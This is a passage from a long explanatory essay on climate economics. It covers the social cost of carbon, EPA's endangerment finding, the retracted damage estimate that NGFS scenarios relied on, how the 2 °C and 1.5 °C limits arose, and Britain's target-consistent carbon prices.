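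EPA could have published this calculation without endorsing any social cost of carbon. Circular A-4 recommends this kind of "break-even" analysis when an agency cannot put a value on something important, and Clark's memorandum directs agencies to follow the circular in the rare cases where they do price emissions. Readers could then see how large the harm must be to change the decision and compare that with whatever estimate they trust.

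EPA also applied its "too great" standard for uncertainty unevenly. Its four scenarios differ in oil prices and in whether they count fuel costs for more than two and a half years. Those assumptions alone moved the result by $1.1 trillion. EPA handled that uncertainty by publishing all four results, and it could have done the same with four carbon prices.

Some states still require the use of a social cost of carbon. Washington State's 2019 clean electricity law requires utilities to use the federal group's August 2016 figures at the 2.5% discount rate, adjusted for inflation. The federal government has withdrawn the document containing those figures twice, but the state law cites it directly and doesn't depend on its federal status. In 2023, Minnesota's legislature told the state's utility regulator to adopt the values in EPA's draft report, with 2% as the central discount rate. Colorado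 requires its regulator to count a social cost of carbon when it reviews utilities' plans, and New York's environmental agency publishes its own values. Figures written into a statute are hard to remove but also hard to correct, and Washington's utilities plan with damage functions that are more than a decade old.

### A legal trigger that needed no IAM

The Clean Air Act had required EPA to set the vehicle standards that it later repealed. Under the Act, EPA must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if its Administrator judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. In December 2009 EPA made that judgement about greenhouse gases, known as the endangerment finding, which automatically obliged it to set standards.

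EPA made that judgement without an IAM, relying mainly on assessments by the US Global Change Research Program, the IPCC and the National Research Council. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA chose them because they were comprehensive, rigorously reviewed and covered each stage from emissions to potential harm. In the finding, EPA examined each kind of harm, including deaths in heat waves, ozone pollution, and damage to crops, water supplies and coasts. It then established that American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

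The legal test has no number in it. Halving or doubling the coefficient in DICE would not change the answer, because either way the harm is well past any reasonable meaning of "endanger". For the same reason, the finding doesn't help determine how strict a standard should be. To decide that, EPA had to compare costs and benefits, which meant going back to the social cost of carbon.

EPA proposed withdrawing the finding in August 2025 and withdrew it in February 2026. The proposal included an alternative argument that disputed the science, but Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) note in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the agency dropped this argument from the final rule. The remaining arguments were mostly about the statute. EPA now reads the Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argues that an agency needs clearer authorization from Congress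 to decide so large a question, and that American vehicle standards are futile because they cannot measurably change the climate.

Kranz and colleagues, who work on environmental law at Harvard, think several of these arguments conflict with the 2007 ruling, in which the Court said agencies may "whittle away" at massive problems over time. They also point out that the futility argument rests partly on a scientific conclusion that the emissions are too small to matter.

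The argument that 4% of world emissions is too little to count would defeat almost any attempt to regulate a diffuse harm. By that reasoning, nearly every source of emissions is too small to regulate, even though the sources together cause all of the warming. A trigger for regulating such a harm has to specify whether it applies to the total or to each contributor's share. In 2009 EPA looked at the total and then asked whether vehicles contributed to it, but in 2026 it asked what vehicles would do by themselves.

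The endangerment finding outlasted every official version of the social cost of carbon. It survived the first Trump administration, and the second needed thirteen months and a full rulemaking to remove it, whereas an executive order removed the social cost of carbon in a day. The difference is partly legal. The finding was a formal rule, which an agency can revoke only by giving notice, taking comments and defending its reasons in court, while the social cost of carbon was only guidance. But the administration also had strong reasons to attack the scientific assessment, and it tried to do so before choosing to argue about the wording of the Clean Air Act instead, which suggests that the strength of the science mattered too.

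### Central banks adopt a damage function

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios for testing banks and economies. Eight institutions founded it in 2017, and its *From Principles to Practice* (2026) reports 152 members. The ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the International Monetary Fund have used the NGFS scenarios.

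*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of models that produces the NGFS scenarios. Three process-based IAMs calculate energy use, emissions and carbon prices under a given set of policies. A simple climate model then calculates the warming from those emissions. A damage function, which process-based IAMs normally lack, converts the warming into lost output, and a macroeconomic model calculates the effects on inflation, interest rates and other variables.

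For the fifth version, Phase V, the NGFS replaced that damage function with one from "The economic commitment of climate change", which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) had published in *Nature* in April 2024. The study used economic data for regions within countries, accounted for rainfall and day-to-day temperature variation, and estimated how long a climate shock affects growth. The NGFS saw it as a middle way between level effects and growth effects. Kotz and his colleagues projected that by mid-century, climate change would leave world income 19% lower than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year.

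NGFS (2024) published the new scenarios that November, seven months after the study. Under existing policies, the projected loss by 2050 rose from about 5% of world output in the previous version to about 15%, and in some other scenarios it quadrupled. Only 1.5 percentage points of the increase under existing policies came from a change in projected temperatures, and most of the rest came from the new function. By 2100, with about 3 °C of warming, the projected loss under existing policies reached 30%, roughly ten times what DICE gives for the same temperature.

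The NGFS warned that the function left out tipping points and future adaptation, and that nobody should use the scenarios alone to weigh the costs and benefits of climate action. Users could easily have missed the warning, because the same document listed "What should happen?" among the questions the scenarios help to answer. Tina Emambakhsh, a financial stability expert at the ECB, also gave cost-benefit analysis as one of the scenarios' purposes in her slides for Global Credit Data's webinar *NGFS Scenarios In Action* (2026), where she spoke in a personal capacity.

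### Uzbekistan

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the original study. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang had found errors in the economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the study projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times as large as earlier estimates of the same kind. When the critics removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss was in line with those estimates.

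One small economy could have this effect on a projection for the whole world because regressions are usually fitted by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. A region whose recorded growth misses the fitted curve by 50 percentage points adds a hundred times as much to that sum as one that misses by 5. A few badly wrong entries can therefore distort the curve, even among thousands of ordinary ones. The projection then applies the distorted curve to every region for decades.

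The other critique, by Christof Schötz of the Technical University of Munich and PIK, concerned the margin of error. Regions of the same country share recessions, currencies and governments, so they don't provide independent evidence. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between any two regions. If a country has 20 regions and r is 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent observations. The margin of error for their average is more than three times as wide as it would be for 20 unrelated regions. Schötz argued that the study's results were no longer statistically significant once the analysis properly allowed for such correlations.

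Kotz and his colleagues accepted most of this. They corrected the data, added controls to limit the influence of anomalies, allowed for some correlation between regions, and posted a new version. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives the new mid-century loss as 17% instead of 19%, or $32 trillion a year instead of $38 trillion. Damage is still about five times the cost of holding warming to 2 °C, down from six times in the original. The uncertainty range widened by more than the central estimate fell, from 11%–29% in the original to 6%–31% in the revision, according to the summary in Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*.

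The small change from 19% to 17% does not show that the estimate is robust, because the revision changed the method as well as the data. Removing the bad data from the original analysis greatly reduced the estimated loss. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls. Schötz also argues that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors reply that the correlations fade with distance.

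*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they take full responsibility for the error and say they will submit a new version for peer review.

Other researchers have defended the size of the estimate. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the institute's own projections, which use different data and so avoid the Uzbekistan problem, agree with the retracted ones in sign and order of magnitude, and are broadly compatible with the early losses found by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. This supports the estimate, but not decisively, because those three economists' preferred version of the temperature relationship later failed Newell and colleagues' tests of prediction. EDHEC also mentions a critique on the website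 of the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, which argues that Kotz and his colleagues exaggerated the damage by adding up delayed effects over too many years. The lobby's members have an interest in lower figures, but the objection concerns how long the effects last, which Ju and colleagues call an unresolved question that strongly affects the size of the damage.

### "Not forecasts"

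After the critiques appeared, the NGFS posted a notice on its website telling users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, it issued a longer statement (NGFS, 2025), which said that its scenarios "are not forecasts" but "accessible tools intended to illustrate plausible pathways", and that users should bear the retraction in mind when applying the Phase V results. Results that do not include the new damage estimates were unaffected, as were the separate short-term scenarios. In a disclaimer, the NGFS said that neither it nor its members accept responsibility for any reliance on the scenarios.

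This reply is partly right. A scenario in which governments keep their existing policies is not a prediction that they will, and an error in Uzbekistan's accounts does not affect that assumption. But the damage function is an empirical claim about how much output will fall for a given amount of warming, and it can be wrong even if the whole exercise is called a scenario. A bank that uses the 15% is still relying on someone having measured the effect of heat correctly.

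The separation between the parts of the model limited how far the error spread. Carbon prices and energy use came from a different part, so a bank studying the risks of a fast move away from fossil fuels could continue. The error could spread further in one set of runs, where the IAM REMIND-MAgPIE integrates the parts more tightly by feeding climate damage back into the economy, which also changes the energy results.

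It also helped that supervisors had not attached an automatic consequence to the number. Emambakhsh's slides recommend using results to inform policy and risk monitoring, and focusing on relative impacts instead of point forecasts. If a rule had raised banks' capital requirements once the modelled loss for 2050 passed 10%, the switch from 5% to 15% in November 2024 would have triggered it. Thirteen months later, with the evidence withdrawn and a revised figure of similar size awaiting review, supervisors would have had no good way to decide whether the rule still applied.

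The study had passed peer review, and the NGFS's policy was to use the most recent science. But the NGFS adopted the function seven months after the study was published, and the published critiques appeared nine months after that. An institution that updates its models faster than other researchers can check them will sometimes adopt errors that a slower one would have avoided. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz also work at PIK, one of the institutes that build the scenarios with the NGFS. Nothing suggests that this affected anyone's judgement, but a new damage function that triples the headline loss is a good candidate for independent review. The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

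Phase V remained the current set of long-term scenarios, and Emambakhsh still presented it that way in February 2026. The NGFS promised an updated method for Phase VI, which it expects to publish at the end of 2026. In its July strategy, the NGFS mentions an enhanced assessment of physical risk but doesn't name a damage function, and it leaves possible changes to the modelling framework for Phase VII. On 23 October 2026, the latest items on the NGFS's publications list did not yet include Phase VI.

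## Did models set the 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits?

The temperature limits in climate treaties did not come from IAMs. Scientists proposed 2 °C from rough arguments about past climates, and governments repeated it until it was familiar. Governments then asked modellers how to meet it. The 1.5 °C limit came mainly from countries that thought 2 °C was too dangerous for them.

### Two degrees before the treaties

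Long before he built DICE, Nordhaus (1975) wrote in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C above the temperature at the time would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. As a first approximation, he thought it reasonable to stay well within natural variation. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) reports that he made the same remark in another 1970s paper, and that it was tangential to both. Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who researched the history of the target, call the remark perhaps the first suggestion of 2 °C as a critical limit for policy.

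Nordhaus limited carbon dioxide in his model, rather than temperature. He allowed the concentration in the air to double, which he expected to cause 0.6 to 2.4 °C of warming, and the model then calculated the cheapest mix of fuels that stayed within that limit. He also tried increases of 50% and 200%. He knew of no earlier proposal for such a standard, and he called his figures "rough guesses" and his way of choosing them "deeply unsatisfactory". In DICE-2023, a doubling eventually causes 3 °C of warming, which is above his range, so by that estimate his limit would not keep warming to 2 °C.

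Other people reached the same figure by different routes. *2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) traced the number through scientific papers and negotiating texts and found no clear origin. One influence was the practice of comparing climate models by how much they warm when carbon dioxide doubles. The results ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so figures near 2 °C were already common. In 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed a 2 °C limit but warned that warming beyond 1 °C might bring rapid and unpredictable changes and extensive damage to ecosystems. At about the same time, Vellinga and Swart used 2 °C as the threshold of danger in a "traffic light" scheme. Cointe and colleagues describe this as a more or less arbitrary value that illustrated how governments might set a long-term goal.

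### The tolerable window

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, known by its German initials WBGU, gave the most explicit derivation. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) began with the range of global average temperatures in recent geological history. The coldest was 10.4 °C, in the last ice age, and the warmest was 16.1 °C, in the Eemian warm period before it. The council widened this range by 0.5 °C at each end to get a "tolerable window" of 9.9 to 16.6 °C. It put the temperature of the time at 15.3 °C, so the remaining room was:

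16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 = 1.3 °C

The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* report gives the council's limit as 2 °C above the pre-industrial temperature. That implies a pre-industrial average of about 14.6 °C and about 0.7 °C of warming by 1995.

The council added the half degree as a judgement, explaining that it had set all its bounds generously so as not to overstate the emissions cuts required. Without that margin, the limit would have been 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The match with the later treaty limit is a coincidence, but this single safety margin was as large as the entire gap between the disputed limits of 2 °C and 1.5 °C.

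The argument from past climates also applies more to ecosystems than to people. Sea level in the Eemian was at least 5 metres higher than it is now, but there were no coastal cities then, so the period doesn't show how such a rise would affect them.

WBGU also set a limit on the rate of warming, based on its economic cost. It assumed that the most the world could bear to lose was 5% of its output. Most studies estimated that warming of 0.2 °C per decade would cost 1–2% of output a year, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. The council thought it realistic that these would raise the cost to 5%, so it set the maximum rate at 0.2 °C per decade. It also assumed that the tolerable rate falls to zero as the temperature approaches the top of the window.

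The council used models only after that. It ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle backwards, from the window to the emissions that would keep the climate inside it. Total future emissions had to stay below about 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, and yearly emissions had to fall almost to zero over several centuries. The council's preferred path cut emissions by just under 1% a year until 2155. The council considered comparing the cost of adapting to climate change with the cost of preventing it, as a cost-benefit IAM does, but decided the uncertainties were still too great. *The TW Approach*, a later paper on the method, places it between models that calculate an optimal policy and models that describe the effects of warming in detail for people to judge.

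WBGU called the exercise a thought experiment. Its strength is that readers can find and change the value judgements in its few lines of arithmetic, which is much harder with an optimal temperature from an IAM.

### From Brussels to Paris

In 1996 the European Union's environment ministers became the first political body to adopt the 2 °C limit. They cited the serious risk from the projected warming and how fast it was expected to happen, and said that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should guide efforts to cut emissions. But 550 parts per million is about double the pre-industrial level, and in DICE-2023 a concentration just under it eventually causes almost 3 °C of warming. The temperature and concentration limits were compatible only if the climate was less sensitive than most scientists now think.

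The IPCC mentioned the 2 °C limit in its 2001 report as a European Union position and said that mentioning it did not imply agreement that it was desirable. In 2009, the Copenhagen Accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. Cointe and colleagues point out that scientists had never clearly made that recommendation.

Before Copenhagen, negotiators had discussed linked goals for temperature, concentrations and emissions. They could agree only on the temperature goal of 2 °C, which Cointe and colleagues describe as the easiest to understand but "the vaguest and the least directly binding". Countries formally adopted it at Cancún in 2010 and agreed to review whether it was strict enough.

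The Alliance of Small Island States, which had rejected 2 °C as insufficient in talks before 2008, pressed for a lower limit. By 2015 more than a hundred countries supported 1.5 °C. The review included a long dialogue between experts and negotiators. The report on that dialogue concluded that it was inadequate to treat up to 2 °C of warming as safe, and that 2 °C was better seen as a line to defend, with less warming being preferable. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments undertook to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

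The evidence for a stricter limit was much better than anything the ministers had in 1996. It showed that less warming is better, but not that the limit should be 1.5 °C rather than 1.4 or 1.6 °C. Governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C only when they adopted the limit, and the report appeared in 2018.

### What makes a good limit

*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) found that no scientific assessment had defended 2 °C as a safe level of warming. The IPCC could not have done so, because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The paper describes 2 °C as a compromise between what governments thought achievable and what they thought tolerable, and compares it to a single speed limit for all roads.

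They separate the choice of which quantity to limit from the choice of where to set the limit. A good target quantity should be clearly connected to the harm that policymakers want to prevent, and it should be easy to communicate. Scientists should be able to observe its present and past values accurately, and should understand how people have affected it and could control it.

Global average temperature does well on these criteria. Thermometer records go back more than a century, and warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, which ties the target directly to human action. But the "pre-industrial" baseline is vague, since the IPCC has used 1750 and there are no global measurements from before about 1850. Temperature also misses some harms, such as ocean acidification.

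The alternatives to a temperature limit have worse problems. Instruments measure greenhouse gas concentrations well, but warming would continue for decades after concentrations stopped rising. Sea level responds over thousands of years. The heat entering the whole climate system appeals to physicists as a measure, but the ocean record is short and uncertain. Targets for local harm are closer to what people care about, but more specific targets have worse historical records and less certain projections.

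Knutti and colleagues also mention the cost of climate impacts as a possible target. By their own criteria it would be a poor one. DICE can calculate that warming has reduced world output by 3%, but nobody can observe what output would have been without warming. A government that disputed the figure could check it only against another model, whereas it could check a temperature against thermometer readings.

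Choosing the right level for the limit is harder. Knutti and colleagues find little evidence of a single global threshold that separates safe from dangerous warming, although some local systems have clear ones. Harm can rise steeply even without a threshold. For example, the number of very hot days grows about sixfold with 1 °C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2 °C. The choice of limit depends on how people weigh the risks against the cost of avoiding them, and on who bears the risks and the cost.

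### The economists' optimum

Cost-benefit IAMs calculate an optimal level of warming, and for decades that level was well above the limit governments chose. In the 2016 version of DICE, the optimal path reached about 3.5 °C in 2100. The 2023 version gives 2.6 °C. Nordhaus was the first to suggest a 2 °C limit, but his later calculations did not support it.

Some later studies find a lower optimal temperature, mainly because they assume more damage. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst et al., 2023) built damage functions from physical models of climate impacts and put them into three IAMs. Its central estimate is that 3 °C of warming would reduce world output in 2100 by 10–12%, compared with 3.1% in DICE-2023. With central discount rates, the optimal temperature was below 2 °C, even though the damage functions left out biodiversity loss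 and tipping points.

This result departs from DICE less than it appears to. Tripling the damage function in DICE-2023 is enough to make the 2 °C limit worthwhile, and van der Wijst and colleagues use a damage figure for 3 °C that is more than three times as large as DICE's. The two camps disagree more about how much harm warming does and how much weight to give the future than about how to calculate an optimum.

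These studies don't prove that the limit was right. They appeared after governments had chosen it, and modellers know which answer would be welcome. Fitting a model to the Paris goals is harmless when modellers declare it, as they did in the 2023 study of DICE's discount parameters, but readers can't easily detect it when modellers do so by choosing one defensible damage function over another. The optimum in DICE also moved by 0.9 °C in seven years, more than the 0.5 °C between the two treaty limits, so a treaty based on it would have needed renegotiating with each new version.

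### Meeting the limit on paper

Once governments had a limit, process-based IAMs became more useful to them than DICE. Warming is roughly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall in a straight line, they must reach zero in 50 years (½ × 40 × 50 = 1,000). If people can later remove 500 billion tonnes from the air, they can emit 1,500 billion tonnes first, and the decline can take 75 years. The temperature may pass the limit and then come back down, which modellers call overshoot.

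The favoured method in the models was to grow plants, burn them for energy and store the carbon dioxide underground. The plants take carbon from the air as they grow, so storing it lowers the concentration in the atmosphere. With costs discounted at 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 54 years' time costs about $14 in today's money, so a cost-minimising model will choose it over a cut that costs $50 now. Such a model will therefore tend to postpone some emissions cuts if it includes cheap enough removal.

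The idea of removing carbon dioxide from the air is as old as the 2 °C limit. In 1975, Nordhaus reassured readers that emissions were reversible because people could remove carbon dioxide by "running combustion in reverse". Removal had become central by the time of the IPCC's 2014 report. In *Betting on negative emissions*, Fuss and colleagues (2014) counted 116 scenarios consistent with keeping warming below 2 °C. In 101 of them, the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits at some point after 2050.

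Many scenarios were optimistic in other ways. Knutti and colleagues selected 167 that had at least a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C, and 120 of them assumed that coordinated global action began in 2010, five years before they wrote. The standard low-cost scenarios also assumed perfect foresight and the participation of every country.

Scenario databases also have a selection effect. When a model can't meet a limit, it produces no pathway, so the database leaves out the failed attempt. *Counting only the hits?* (Tavoni and Tol, 2010) argues that averaging only the successful runs makes strict targets look cheaper than they are. A large collection of scenarios that meet 2 °C is therefore weak evidence that meeting it is likely or affordable.

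*The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) called reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". The scenarios typically needed plantations covering one to two times the area of India, and carbon capture at power stations had made little progress in two decades. If removal fails, people who had no say in the decision will live with the extra warming. *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2017) adds that pathways can influence the future they describe. By including removal on a huge scale, the IPCC's pathways helped make it a normal part of climate policy before the public had discussed whether it was acceptable.

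*Navigating the political* (van Beek et al., 2022) examines how modellers responded to the 1.5 °C goal and describes "political calibration", in which modellers keep adjusting their work to what policymakers need while trying to protect its scientific credibility. Few published scenarios met 1.5 °C before the Paris Agreement, but many did by 2018, because modellers responded to the new goal by changing their assumptions about technology, behaviour and policy until their models could produce scenarios that met it.

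Modellers reply that governments asked what it would take to meet the limit, and that their pathways describe this without predicting that anyone will follow them. That is a good reply if readers see the assumptions. It is less convincing when a politician hears only that 1.5 °C is "still feasible", and not that this depends on plantations the size of a subcontinent.

Modellers have also answered the criticism with better scenarios. Grubler and colleagues (2018) published a pathway to 1.5 °C in which the world uses 40% less energy by 2050 and needs no engineered removal of carbon dioxide. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2018) found that changes in diet, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other gases could greatly reduce the need for removal, though rarely to nothing. Rogelj and colleagues (2019) criticised the usual practice of setting a target only for 2100, which encourages overshoot,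 and proposed limiting peak warming instead. Modellers thereby conceded part of the criticism, since the new pathways showed that heavy dependence on removal came partly from how they had framed the problem.

### After the limit

In 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) stopped presenting 1.5 °C as a limit the world could still avoid crossing. As Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026) reports, UNEP said in September that the challenge had shifted "from avoiding overshoot to navigating it", though 1.5 °C remained the central benchmark. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the agency called the breach "imminent and unavoidable" in its annual Emissions Gap Report of 21 October. Even in the report's lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century before declining.

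United Nations offices described the same finding differently. UNEP wrote that countries could still keep the Paris goals within reach, while UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, called the 1.5 °C goal "no longer viable" in the headline of *Climate* (2026). Both descriptions make sense, because 1.5 °C has failed as a ceiling but returning to it by 2100 is still possible in the models.

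That return depends on carbon dioxide removal even more than the old pathways did. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) states that no currently assessed pathway stabilises warming at 1.5 °C without first exceeding it, and that those that return by 2100 need substantial removal. By the IPCC's central estimate, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45 °C of warming. If removal lowers the temperature at the same rate, cooling by 0.2 to 0.3 °C means removing roughly 440 to 670 billion tonnes, or 11 to 16 years of current emissions, in addition to offsetting any continuing emissions. Knutti and colleagues warn that thawing permafrost could release more carbon and raise the total.

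UNEP also changed the scenario against which it measures governments' pledges. The old one avoided significant overshoot and assumed cuts began in 2020. The new one allows such overshoot and assumes strict action began in 2025, although emissions that year were about the same as in 2024. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, the gap between full delivery of the pledges and the 1.5 °C scenario in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes. Under the old scenario it would have been 25 billion, so the change of scenario alone reduced the gap by more than a third.

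UNEP had a good reason, since a path that starts in 2020 is no use for planning in 2026. It also published both figures. The new path is still demanding, as it requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while the pledges would cut them by 11–15%. But if the benchmark moves whenever governments miss it, they can fall behind for years and still be told that the goal is within reach. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the September report barely mentions phasing out fossil fuels.

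Knutti and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody had settled whether a temperature target was a threshold never to cross or a long-term goal that the world could exceed for a time. Governments could leave this open while warming was below the limit. UNEP now in effect treats 1.5 °C as a long-term goal, so it can still be used to measure how far and for how long the world exceeds it. But unlike the Swiss law on heating fuels, the Paris Agreement contains no measure that takes effect automatically when the world misses the target.

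## What changed when models were used for scenarios instead of optimal policies?

Once governments had a limit to meet, some stopped using models to find the best policy. In pricing, Britain replaced estimates of climate damage with the cost of meeting a target. In projection, the IPCC and the modellers who work with it published sets of scenarios and declined to say how likely each one was. Both changes responded to what Rising and colleagues call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

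### Britain changes the question

According to the UK government's *Carbon valuation*, a British government working paper in 2002 suggested valuing a tonne of carbon dioxide at £19, within a range of £10 to £38, based on an estimate of damage. In 2007 officials moved to the Stern Review's damage estimate of £25.50, which rose by 2% a year.

Two years later the government stopped using damage estimates to judge individual policies. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) gives the reasons. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon, or about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The department saw no strong evidence for choosing a squared damage function over a cubed one, several years before Pindyck made the same complaint. It also found the calculation circular, because the damage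 from one more tonne depends on how much greenhouse gas will be in the air, and the best amount of gas depends on that damage. DICE avoids this by solving for both at once, so the problem mainly affects officials who want to take a price from the model without using the rest of it.

The Climate Change Act of 2008 also gave the department a more practical reason. It committed Britain to cutting its emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2050, with a binding budget for every five years. A price based on damage estimates might have been too low to meet those budgets, or higher than necessary. The department kept the damage estimates as one piece of evidence for setting the targets themselves.

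### Reading a price off the curve

To find a target-consistent carbon price, analysts list the ways of cutting emissions, put them in order of cost and work up the list until the cuts add up to the target. The cost of the last tonne they need is the price. Suppose a country must cut its yearly emissions by 30 million tonnes and has four options:

| Measure | Possible cut, million tonnes a year | Running total | Cost per tonne |
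|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating homes | 10 | 10 | £20 |
| Wind power in place of gas | 12 | 22 | £60 |
| Heat pumps | 15 | 37 | £150 |
| Steel made with hydrogen | 10 | 47 | £300 |

Insulation and wind supply 22 million tonnes, so the last 8 million must come from heat pumps, and the price is £150 a tonne. A transport ministry bus scheme that saves carbon at £100 a tonne then passes the test, and one that costs £200 a tonne fails, because each tonne the scheme saves replaces one that heat pumps would have saved at £150.

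This calculation does not use any estimate of climate damage. If the government raises the target from 30 to 40 million tonnes, the price doubles to £300, even if nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

In 2009 Britain needed two carbon prices, because the European Union's trading scheme capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Under a cap, a policy that saves a tonne in one factory frees a permit for another factory to use, so total emissions stay the same and the saving is worth only the price of the permit. The department expected permits to cost £25 a tonne in 2020. For the rest of the economy, it used an abatement curve to set a price of £60, with a range of £30 to £90. The old damage-based value would have reached about £33 by then, so the switch lowered the price in some sectors and nearly doubled it in others.

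The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) replaced both with one much higher series, which gave £241 for emissions in 2020. After adjusting for inflation, that is about three times the old figure for uncapped sectors. Britain had since adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and was aiming to limit warming to 1.5 °C. Renewable power and batteries had become cheaper than expected, which should have lowered the price, but the stricter targets and a new method of calculation raised it by more.

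The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (December 2025) gives a central value of £273 for a tonne emitted in 2025, rising to £398 in 2050, both in 2022 prices. Analysts are supposed to test their results with values 50% higher and lower. Officials valued the carbon savings from a 2025 change to the rules on clean heating at £153 million, so the test would give a range of roughly £77 million to £230 million.

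### The judgements behind £273

The British series depends on a single figure, £326 for 2040 in 2020 prices, which the government took from the median carbon price in a set of IPCC scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little overshoot. It calculated the prices for other years by assuming growth of 1.5% a year. For 2026 this gives 326 / 1.015^14, or about £264, with a range of £132 to £396.

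The government's own model of a world carbon market gave £576 for 2040. The same calculation, starting from that figure, gives about £468 for 2026, which is outside the official range. The government preferred the IPCC scenarios because they came from many models, were peer reviewed and were independent of it. Those are good reasons, but they are about the credibility of the source, not the price, and £576 was still within the middle half of the IPCC's prices for 2040.

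The choice of year also matters. The IPCC median for 2030 was £163, and a series built on that would give about £154 for 2026. Officials rejected an early year because it would not reflect the expensive cuts that come later, and 2050 because the models rely on guesses about technologies that far ahead. A different but defensible choice could therefore have lowered the price by 42% or raised it by 77%, with the same target and published evidence.

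### Prices for Paris and for net zero

After the Paris Agreement, economists tried to set similar prices for the world. The High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices (2017), led by Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that meeting the Paris temperature goal would require a carbon price of at least $40–80 a tonne by 2020 and $50–100 by 2030, if other policies also supported the change. The commission's 13 members (Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition, *Leading Economists*, 2017) based these ranges on experience in industry and government as well as on models, so the ranges are partly expert judgement of the kind Pindyck wanted, but about costs instead of catastrophes.

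Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid long projections in *Net Zero Carbon Prices*. Their method starts with a target year for net zero and an emissions path to it, such as a straight line. Analysts then use a process-based IAM to find the carbon price that, alongside other policies such as efficiency standards, would keep emissions on that path for the next ten years or so. They repeat the exercise as technology and policy change.

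For the United States, the 2025 carbon price came to $32 a tonne with net zero in 2060, $52 with net zero in 2050 and $93 with net zero in 2040. Changing only the date from 2060 to 2040 therefore nearly triples the price. *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon* reports that when the date stayed at 2050 and other inputs varied, such as oil prices and the strength of the accompanying policies, the 2025 price ranged only from $34 to $64. *Net zero-consistent carbon pricing*, the modellers' own account of the study, urges considerable caution because the results cover one country and come from one model.

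### In defence of pricing damage

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) urged the Biden administration to keep the social cost of carbon rather than switch to a carbon price set to meet an emissions target. Their main objection to a target-consistent price is that it begins with a political decision. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, so its price would have been zero. Aldy and colleagues expected a damage estimate with a documented scientific basis and regular peer review to be harder for a hostile government to undercut.

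Events have not supported that expectation. The second Trump administration all but ended the pricing of emissions in 2025, while Britain has kept its method since 2009 under governments of both main parties. But the British price has lasted more because of the Climate Change Act than because of any merit of abatement curves. The Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act, and without a target the government could not read a price off the curve.

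Aldy and colleagues also deny that the switch reduces uncertainty. In the IPCC's 1.5 °C scenarios, the necessary carbon prices ran from $135 to $5,500 a tonne, partly because assumptions about carbon removal and other immature technologies differ between models. Even for 2 °C, prices in the IPCC's database varied more than the American working group's simulations of the social cost of carbon. This is a serious objection to preferring target-consistent prices because they look more certain. Their real advantage is that people can correct them as new evidence arrives each year on what wind farms and heat pumps cost, whereas nobody will observe the damage from 4 °C of warming in time to use it.

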